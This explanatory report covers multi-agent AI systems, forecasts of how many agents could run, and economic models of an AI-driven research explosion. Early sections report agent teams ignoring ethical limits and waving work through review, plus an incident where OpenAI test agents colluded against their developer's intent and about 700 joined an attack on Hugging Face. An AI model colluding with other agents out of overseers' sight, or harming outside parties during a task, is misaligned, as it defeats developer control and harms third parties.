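Dividing work among agents can make them behave less ethically, even if none of them sets a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases brought by US regulators. One was to raise a bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discrimination. The other two tasks were software projects. In one, agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

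With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each consulting proposal gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Refusing a job counted as ethical, and single agents refused more jobs, but this explained only about 22 percent of the gap in an AI grader's scores.

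Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical limits, so an agent preparing financial projections didn't consider whom the plan might hurt. When other agents objected, their teammates often ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to approve work without checking it properly.

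Some of the gap may exist because the teams were more effective. In the software tasks, no solution could fully satisfy both the business goal and the ethical one, so a system that pursued the business goal more thoroughly would tend to score worse on ethics. The result is still a concern, because companies use teams to get more done.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. But it stayed at 0.14 in the other software task, which was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more readers. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

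### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult security test, and each was supposed to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy that assigned jobs. About 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger says OpenAI had removed the agents' usual safeguards for the test.

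The incident is strong evidence that current agents can divide up work without being told to. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment only had to choose the same letter, and researchers set up the large teams that worked on mathematics. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in some environments, which may have made this easier. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the incident was collusion, because the agents cooperated when their developer wanted them to work separately.

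The incident also resembled some of the experiments. Pavlova and Tanaka report that a few agents formed a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade their work, and that this belief spread and helped motivate the attack. A few agents had ethical doubts, but their doubts rarely changed what they did.

However, the incident doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together, because nobody compared them with the same number of agents working alone. Most of the agents in the test never joined the group, perhaps because they declined to or never found the others.

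## How do forecasters estimate how many AI agents could run?

OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but some forecasters expect a population of millions or even billions within a few years. They start by dividing the compute available for running models by the compute that each agent needs:

agents = running compute / compute per agent

To compare the agents with people, they then allow for how fast the agents think, how long they work and how good their work is:

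equivalent workers = agents × speed × hours × quality

Forecasters measure an agent's speed, hours and quality relative to a human worker. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. If it thinks five times as fast as a person but gets half as much done per thought, it counts as 4.2 × 5 × 0.5, or about 10 workers. Companies keep most of the inputs secret, and errors in estimating them multiply. A forecaster who overestimates three inputs by a factor of three each gets an answer 27 times too high.

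### Where the inputs come from

Researchers estimate the computing power available to run AI models by counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies mainly on companies' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports. Researchers then have to guess what share of the chips is used to run models, because the same chips can also train models or test ideas.

Compute per agent depends on the model and on how fast each agent has to respond, since the same chip can serve many agents slowly or a few quickly. It also depends on memory, because the chips store each agent's history so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it at every step. Long histories can fill the memory while the chips still have computing power to spare. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes one way to measure all this, which is to run many agents at once on the same hardware and record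 how long each waits for its first token, how fast it writes after that, and how many tokens the server handles in total.

Quality is the hardest input to measure, and the best-known estimate for a single company shows how much depends on it.

### OpenAI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its model GPT-5 could do. From press reports, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used the equivalent of about 480,000 to run models. Chips generating text do only a small part of the calculation they could do in theory, so Epoch assumed they would do 5 to 30 percent of that maximum, which gave about 10^25 operations a day.

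A model needs roughly two operations per parameter in use to produce a token. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, or 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and from this it estimated 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Its second estimate, based on ChatGPT's traffic, was 20 trillion tokens a day, from about 4 billion messages at 4,000 tokens each plus a quarter as many tokens from other companies' software. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

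Epoch then converted tokens directly into equivalent numbers of workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In software tests by the research organisation METR, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

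The METR conversion seems better because it measures finished work, though only on software tasks. Older forecasts often compared chips with the human brain instead. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, the same compute equals only about 100,000 workers. The choice of conversion can change the estimate 800-fold for the same number of chips.

### The Navier–Stokes run as an example

The Navier–Stokes agents worked for up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 41 per second. By Epoch's measure, this is about five times the speed of human thought.

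The team averaged about 35 billion tokens a day. Epoch's conversions, which assume that people work eight hours every day, give very different numbers of workers:

| Conversion | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Working hours only | 30,000 |
| Human thinking speed | 148,000 |
| 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 44,000 |
| 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 4,400 |

Agents joined partway through, so 880,000 hours is an upper bound and 41 tokens per second is a lower bound. If only 5,000 agents were running on average, they worked for 440,000 hours in total and each wrote 82 tokens per second. The last three rows of the table would stay the same, because they depend only on the total number of tokens. The lower bound on speed also assumes that this group wrote all 130 billion tokens. If OpenAI's total includes other groups that worked on the problem, the agents in this group may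 have been slower.

None of these figures measures what the agents achieved. Neither 4,400 nor 148,000 ordinary office workers would have solved the problem in four days, because they wouldn't know the mathematics. Treating quality as a multiplier works reasonably well when people and agents can both do a job and one is faster, but it fails when only one of them can do it.

### How fast is capacity growing?

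According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Much of this growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Over that year, computing power grew only 2.6×, measured in 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI.

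Epoch's index, as the Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens of history in memory and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. Chips with more and faster memory therefore score much higher. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, a much larger gap than in the speed of their 8-bit operations. By mid-2026, the two newest families of Nvidia chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing power.

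The 90 percent range for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times, but that covers only uncertainty about which chips companies have sold. The index measures what hardware could do in theory. When Epoch compared it with the speed of a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half as many tokens as predicted. Such an error affects the estimate of growth less than the estimate of population size, because it cancels out of the growth estimate if older chips fall short by the same proportion.

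Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, growth in total capacity has to fall towards that rate. Nvidia's next big upgrade, from the GB300 to the VR200, should also multiply capacity per chip by only about 2.2.

Small differences in the growth rate become large ones after three years:

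| Growth per year | Growth over three years | 7 million workers become |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 109 million |
| 3.3 times | 36 times | 252 million |
| 4.6 times | 97 times | 681 million |

The last column is calculated as if OpenAI keeps the same share of the world's capacity and its agents need the same hardware as before. Neither is likely, because a company can increase its share by outspending others, and its best models may become more expensive or much cheaper to run.

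### From 33 million agents to 1.9 billion

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on all the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many GB300 chips the expected memory shipments could supply, then multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

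Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run on the most capable current models. If these agents never stopped, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound.

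These figures adjust only for hours worked, not for speed or quality. They also assume that all the chips run agents. If only a fifth did, while the rest trained models or did other work, the range for the best models would fall to 7–34 million. Delays in building data centres would reduce it further.

Companies may also not find enough paying work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will be only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Based on the Navier–Stokes figures and the GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used, one agent-hour cost about $7.40 in output tokens, so 33 million agents running nonstop would cost over $2 trillion a year. Prices are falling quickly, though, which should increase demand while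 lowering what each agent earns.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, popularised the idea of a huge AI workforce in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected the computers that trained the model to be able to run this many copies, given the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

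Forecasters compare the compute used to train a model with the compute needed to run it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. The computers that trained the model could therefore process about 3D tokens in the time the training took, whatever the model's size. A larger model needs more compute per copy, but its developer must already have more compute to train it in the same time.

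Suppose a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days. Afterwards, the cluster could process 900 billion tokens a day, enough for about 250,000 agents at the Navier–Stokes speed, or half as many at ten times human thinking speed. Running a million agents at the higher speed would take about eight times as much compute, and possibly more, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

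But a company can also use compute outside its training cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's compute in 2025. A forecast for the whole world can therefore be several times higher than one for the leading companies, even if both use the same model.

### A million copies in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company could run about one million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. Large efficiency gains before then would let the company do this with only 6 percent of its compute, mostly on chips specialised for running models.

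One million agents working at 50 times human speed and for 4.2 times as many hours are equivalent to 210 million human workers, before any adjustment for being superintelligent. The small share of compute used to run them is plausible for a company that needs most of its chips for experiments. But the forecast depends heavily on efficiency gains that the agents are supposed to help produce.

In the main scenario, a fictional company runs a smaller population of 200,000 copies in March 2027. The forecasters treat these as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. They expect this to speed up progress in algorithms only about fourfold, because programming is just one part of research and extra programmers can't do much while they wait for experiments.

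### Growth of 25 times a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) focus on the growth of the AI population rather than its size. They estimate that compute for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these rates imply that the AI population grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year, so they say AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster.

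That comparison matters little while AI does only a small part of the research, but it becomes important if AI and people reach the point of contributing equally. A year after that point, AI's contribution would be 25 times as large and people's 1.04 times as large, so the total would be 13 times what it was.

Most of this growth comes from efficiency. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies the total by 16, while growth of 25 times a year multiplies it by more than 15,000. The evidence for the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is largely a fall in prices. Matching GPT-3.5's performance on exam questions cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.04 less than three years later. Epoch AI found a similar trend in newer data, with the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks falling 13-fold each year since 2023.

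Falling prices are an imperfect measure of how many more agents the same chips can run, because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. Cheaper chips also help companies buy more compute, so multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in compute counts some of the progress twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue, without relying on prices, that better training lets a smaller and cheaper model reach the same level of ability.

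They also point out that companies can use the same gains for smarter models instead of more copies, and expect this to help research even more. This is a good reason to treat 25 times as a measure of total effort rather than a headcount. If companies always move to the most capable model, the number of agents could grow much more slowly.

### Billions of agents

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, argued in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI will soon start to automate AI research, leading to much faster progress within a year or two. This could soon produce billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.

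The number is close to Epoch's upper bound, so the hardware may exist by the end of 2027. But 1.9 billion agents would have to run on models as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents as the same chips could run with the best current models. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a model as good as today's best would be that cheap to run in about 11 to 19 months.

But Christiano expects agents far better than today's best, and the first such models will probably be expensive. His forecast therefore depends on AI research making agents more capable and cheaper to run at almost the same time. That could happen if AI speeds up research as much as he expects, but chip production alone won't be enough.

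### Instances are not independent workers

A count of instances depends partly on how a company uses its chips. The same chips could run fifty agents at normal speed, or perhaps a few much faster ones. An agent that starts 100 subagents for one job adds 100 to the count, though the customer still gets one answer. Agents waiting for a program to finish still count as running, but they do no thinking during that time.

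Counting tokens has a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, came from text the model had already processed. Counting these tokens as new work would exaggerate the agents' output more than sixfold. Estimates that count only the tokens agents write, as in the Navier–Stokes example, avoid this problem.

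Copies of a model also make related mistakes, so a vote among many copies can be no more reliable than a vote among far fewer independent agents. This matters much less when each agent has a separate job, such as translating a different document.

An agent that can do many of a person's tasks may still be unable to do the person's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. If agents need people to choose their tasks and check the results, the number of available people could limit how much a large population of agents gets done, even with enough chips to run them.

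## How much faster would research go with millions of AI researchers?

A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million equally good agents would probably not do research a thousand times as fast. Agents would repeat each other's work and compete for the chips they need for experiments, and each discovery would make the next one harder. In the AI 2027 scenario, a workforce equivalent to 1.5 million programmers speeds up progress in algorithms only about fourfold. Most forecasters who expect more rely on a model that economists developed to explain economic growth.

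### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed amount of compute can do, and let L be research effort, measured in researchers. The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995. Applied to AI software, it becomes:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant is c. The parallelization exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30 percent unless research effort grows.

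Both exponents are hard to measure, but history gives their ratio. Suppose efficiency and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates for years. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

λ × growth of L = β × growth of A

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of L

If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

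Now suppose AI takes over all of the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so L grows in proportion to A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so every improvement raises the growth rate. This is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, the agents keep improving the software, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. In these two examples, the first doubling takes a month:

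| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for 3 doublings | 2.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 months | 13.9 months |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11.2 months | 41.8 months |

After three doublings, the two cases are less than two weeks apart, so it would be hard to tell at first which was happening. After 20 doublings, which make software about a million times as efficient, they are two and a half years apart. With β at 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after 15 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. Something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, has to slow growth before then.

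The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ determines how much faster research goes when millions of agents first join it:

| λ | Speed with twice the researchers | Speed with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 63 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.4 | 2.6 times | 16,000 times |

Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore make very different predictions about the first month. They can also disagree about what happens afterwards, because λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), which depends on λ as well as r. For a given r, a smaller λ makes both an explosion and a slowdown more gradual.

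The agents in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound, since agents could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that helped more. But it is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is correct.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They started with how fast software becomes more efficient. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months, while the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency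 doubles about every six months for both training and running models.

They then compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort, mostly using Epoch AI's analyses:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

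The last estimate is the roughest. It comes from dividing the typical improvement in algorithms, 28 percent a year, by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson put more weight on image recognition, where r plausibly lies between 0.8 and 2.4.

These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and instructions. They also leave out new abilities, because it is hard to say how many doublings of efficiency a new ability is worth. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might double r, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But chips became faster and more plentiful during the years they studied, which probably helped researchers find better software. They therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a case where hardware stays fixed.

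The final range therefore depends on three large adjustments that nobody has measured. It includes both slowing and accelerating progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling also takes a month, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last, and the fifth takes about five days. Both calculations set λ to 1. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 3, each doubling takes only 24 percent less time than the last.

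Eth and Davidson also guessed that, initially, the extra researchers might shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two, which is three to six times as fast. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, that speedup would imply a λ of only 0.16 to 0.26, or a higher λ combined with a shortage of compute. Their guess is therefore much lower than the speedup the model gives with λ at 1.

### A value of λ above one

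*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) is the most prominent recent use of the model. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered neural networks, along with Eth, Davidson and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

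Their calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Since 2^1.40 is about 2.6, doubling the number of researchers would make software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that researchers get in each other's way. It could be true if researchers helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work, but the data don't show that they do.

The two values are averages of estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had counts of published papers and a single average rate of software improvement. An average rate can give a rough idea of λ/β but can't separate λ from β. For example, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 would fit the same steady trend as 1.40 with 1.01. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above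 1 unrealistic but hope the ratio is still about right.

But the tenfold speed-up depends on the difference λ − β as well as on the ratio r. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace reaches ten times today's after 17 months, when software is about 360 times as efficient. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, reaching that pace takes about three years and requires software about a million times as efficient. Physical limits could well lower r before then.

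The calculation also has an error that makes progress look too slow. Chan and colleagues start from today's doubling time, although they expect the agents to do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would shorten the doubling time from 4.5 months to about 12 minutes. That is implausible, but even a modest λ would produce some initial jump, which the calculation leaves out. The year and a half is best read as an illustration of how acceleration works, because one of its assumptions makes it too short and another makes it too long.

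The estimates of r also have wide ranges. The central values for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, and only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues argue that the true value could be lower because companies increased compute very quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the apparent returns to research may be returns to compute, as with the Transformer. They add that it could be higher because the estimates leave out most improvements made after a model's main training. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may also be unable to replace one genius, in which case making agents more capable would add more to research than the model assumes.

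### While people still do some of the research

The model starts when AI can do every part of AI research. Before then, the remaining human tasks limit how much extra agents can add. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit:

highest research capacity = H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

H is what human researchers could do alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, even an unlimited number of agents could multiply research capacity by at most 100. If AI can do 99 percent, the limit is 10,000.

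More capable agents raise this limit by taking over more tasks, without adding workers. More efficient software adds workers, which the paper compares to population growth, but it doesn't raise the limit. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Estimates of r based only on efficiency therefore address just one of these two conditions.

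In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps enough with research for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that this acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the gain per point has been about 9 percent since companies launched coding agents.

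The threshold comes from a rough calculation, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the benefit is rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Even then, the acceleration might be narrow, because agents could get very good at improving measurable parts of AI research, such as the speed of a training run, without getting much better at other work.

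### Can thinking replace experiments?

Agents use compute to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If the number of experiments stays fixed, extra researchers help only as far as careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists use σ here too, for how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage sets a limit. When labour and compute start out equally important, even unlimited labour can multiply the total research input by no more than

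2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where σ is 0.83. Even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today, which would still fit a year of progress at today's pace into 12 days. A shortage of compute can therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up.

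*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A stronger response to such a change in prices implies that one input can more easily replace the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for labour to replace compute.

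However, counting experiments instead of compute reversed the result. The largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to researchers, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of thinking can replace an experiment near full scale.

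Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had just 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, so the second result may largely reflect the assumption. When they calculated the price of compute in another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

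Ho and Whitfill later tried the case in between, where σ is exactly 1:

research input = K^ε × L^(1 − ε)

K is the compute used for experiments, and ε is its share of research spending. They estimate that share at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget with some adjustments. If agents become more numerous while K stays fixed, only the remaining third of the input grows with them, so r falls to a third of its usual value, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is well below the threshold.

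They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth in staff and compute instead of from published papers. The estimate is about 0.96 before correcting for fixed compute and 0.32 after. But OpenAI also benefits from outside research, which probably grows more slowly than its own, so the true value could be higher.

The correction assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, but Eth and Davidson argue that it does. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments of a given size. Because both inputs grow together, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

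That reply works only if experiments of a given size stay useful. More efficient training also makes the best models effectively larger, and if experiments have to grow with those models, the company can't run any more experiments than before. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether small experiments show what will work in large models.

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. But the University of Chicago team found for Epoch AI that the largest advances have taken a lot of compute to develop. The GPT-4 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale seems easier than finding a new method that only works at that scale.

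Agents could get more from each experiment by finding bugs before they run it, stopping it once the answer is clear, and comparing the result with everything else they know. They could also work on instructions and tools, which take less compute to test. These are good reasons to expect σ to be above 0, but they don't show that it is above 1.

### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If agents have to train each successor before it can help them, they may spend much of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If a run takes two months and agents make training 30 times as efficient, the next run could use ten times as much effective compute and still finish in about 20 days. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last. Agents could also improve a model without retraining it from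 scratch.

Ord calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor the "generation time". He shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. With a minimum of two months, there could be no more than six generations in a year.

But progress could still be extremely fast. If the first generation doubled efficiency, the next quadrupled it and each later gain was twice as large as the last, six generations would make software about two million times as efficient. Ord's result rules out infinite efficiency in a finite time more clearly than it rules out dangerously fast progress within a year. Whether each generation could improve on the last by so much depends on the same things as before, including compute and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

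### Are copies separate researchers?

In the model, a million copies of one agent also count as a million researchers. Critics object that another copy, unlike another person, doesn't bring different training and ideas. Asking a chatbot for research ideas five times won't make the final idea five times as good. More compute per answer also has strongly diminishing returns, since steady gains in accuracy have required exponential increases in compute.

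Researchers who defend the assumption reply that agents in a laboratory would work on different tasks, so the accuracy of one answer is the wrong comparison. They also imagine a machine that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do now. A company that keeps hiring has to accept candidates who are less and less able than Ava, so copying her could add more to research than hiring does.

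The critics accept that a few Avas would be very useful but expect a company of only Avas to share her blind spots. They point out that science often advances through disagreement. The reply to the critics is convincing for work that a manager can divide and check, such as writing code for a thousand different experiments. It is weaker for deciding which experiments to run, because copies make related mistakes, which limits how much their combined judgement can add.

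This also weakens the argument that agents could make up for limited compute by choosing better experiments. More capable agents would still choose better, but adding copies of the same agent helps least with this task, because the copies might mostly pick the same experiments.

### A ceiling on parallel work

In the standard model, extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but the speed of progress has no maximum. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and another thousandfold increase makes it 63 times as fast again. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be a limit. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over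 several rounds.

He adds what he calls parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's software for agent teams lets one project use more agents. If a company has a million agents but only knows how to keep 10,000 of them usefully busy, another million won't help. The speed of its research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology to use them in parallel.

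Raising the limit takes research too, and that research has limits of its own. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress explodes, as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | Progress explodes, but more slowly |
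| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may speed up, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in his model but no longer sufficient. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth rates, because research rarely reached it.

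AI research is slowed partly by calculations that have to wait for others. More chips can run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over the promising ideas. They can't avoid this coordination by running every possible experiment. Even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

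Trammell gives several reasons why AI teams might coordinate better than people. New agents can start with the same weights and context, so they don't need years of education or weeks to learn about a project. They can share code and complete records of experiments. They presumably won't leave to start a competing company and take what they know with them. He agrees that the shared biases of today's copies are a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can change neural networks much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so he expects AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

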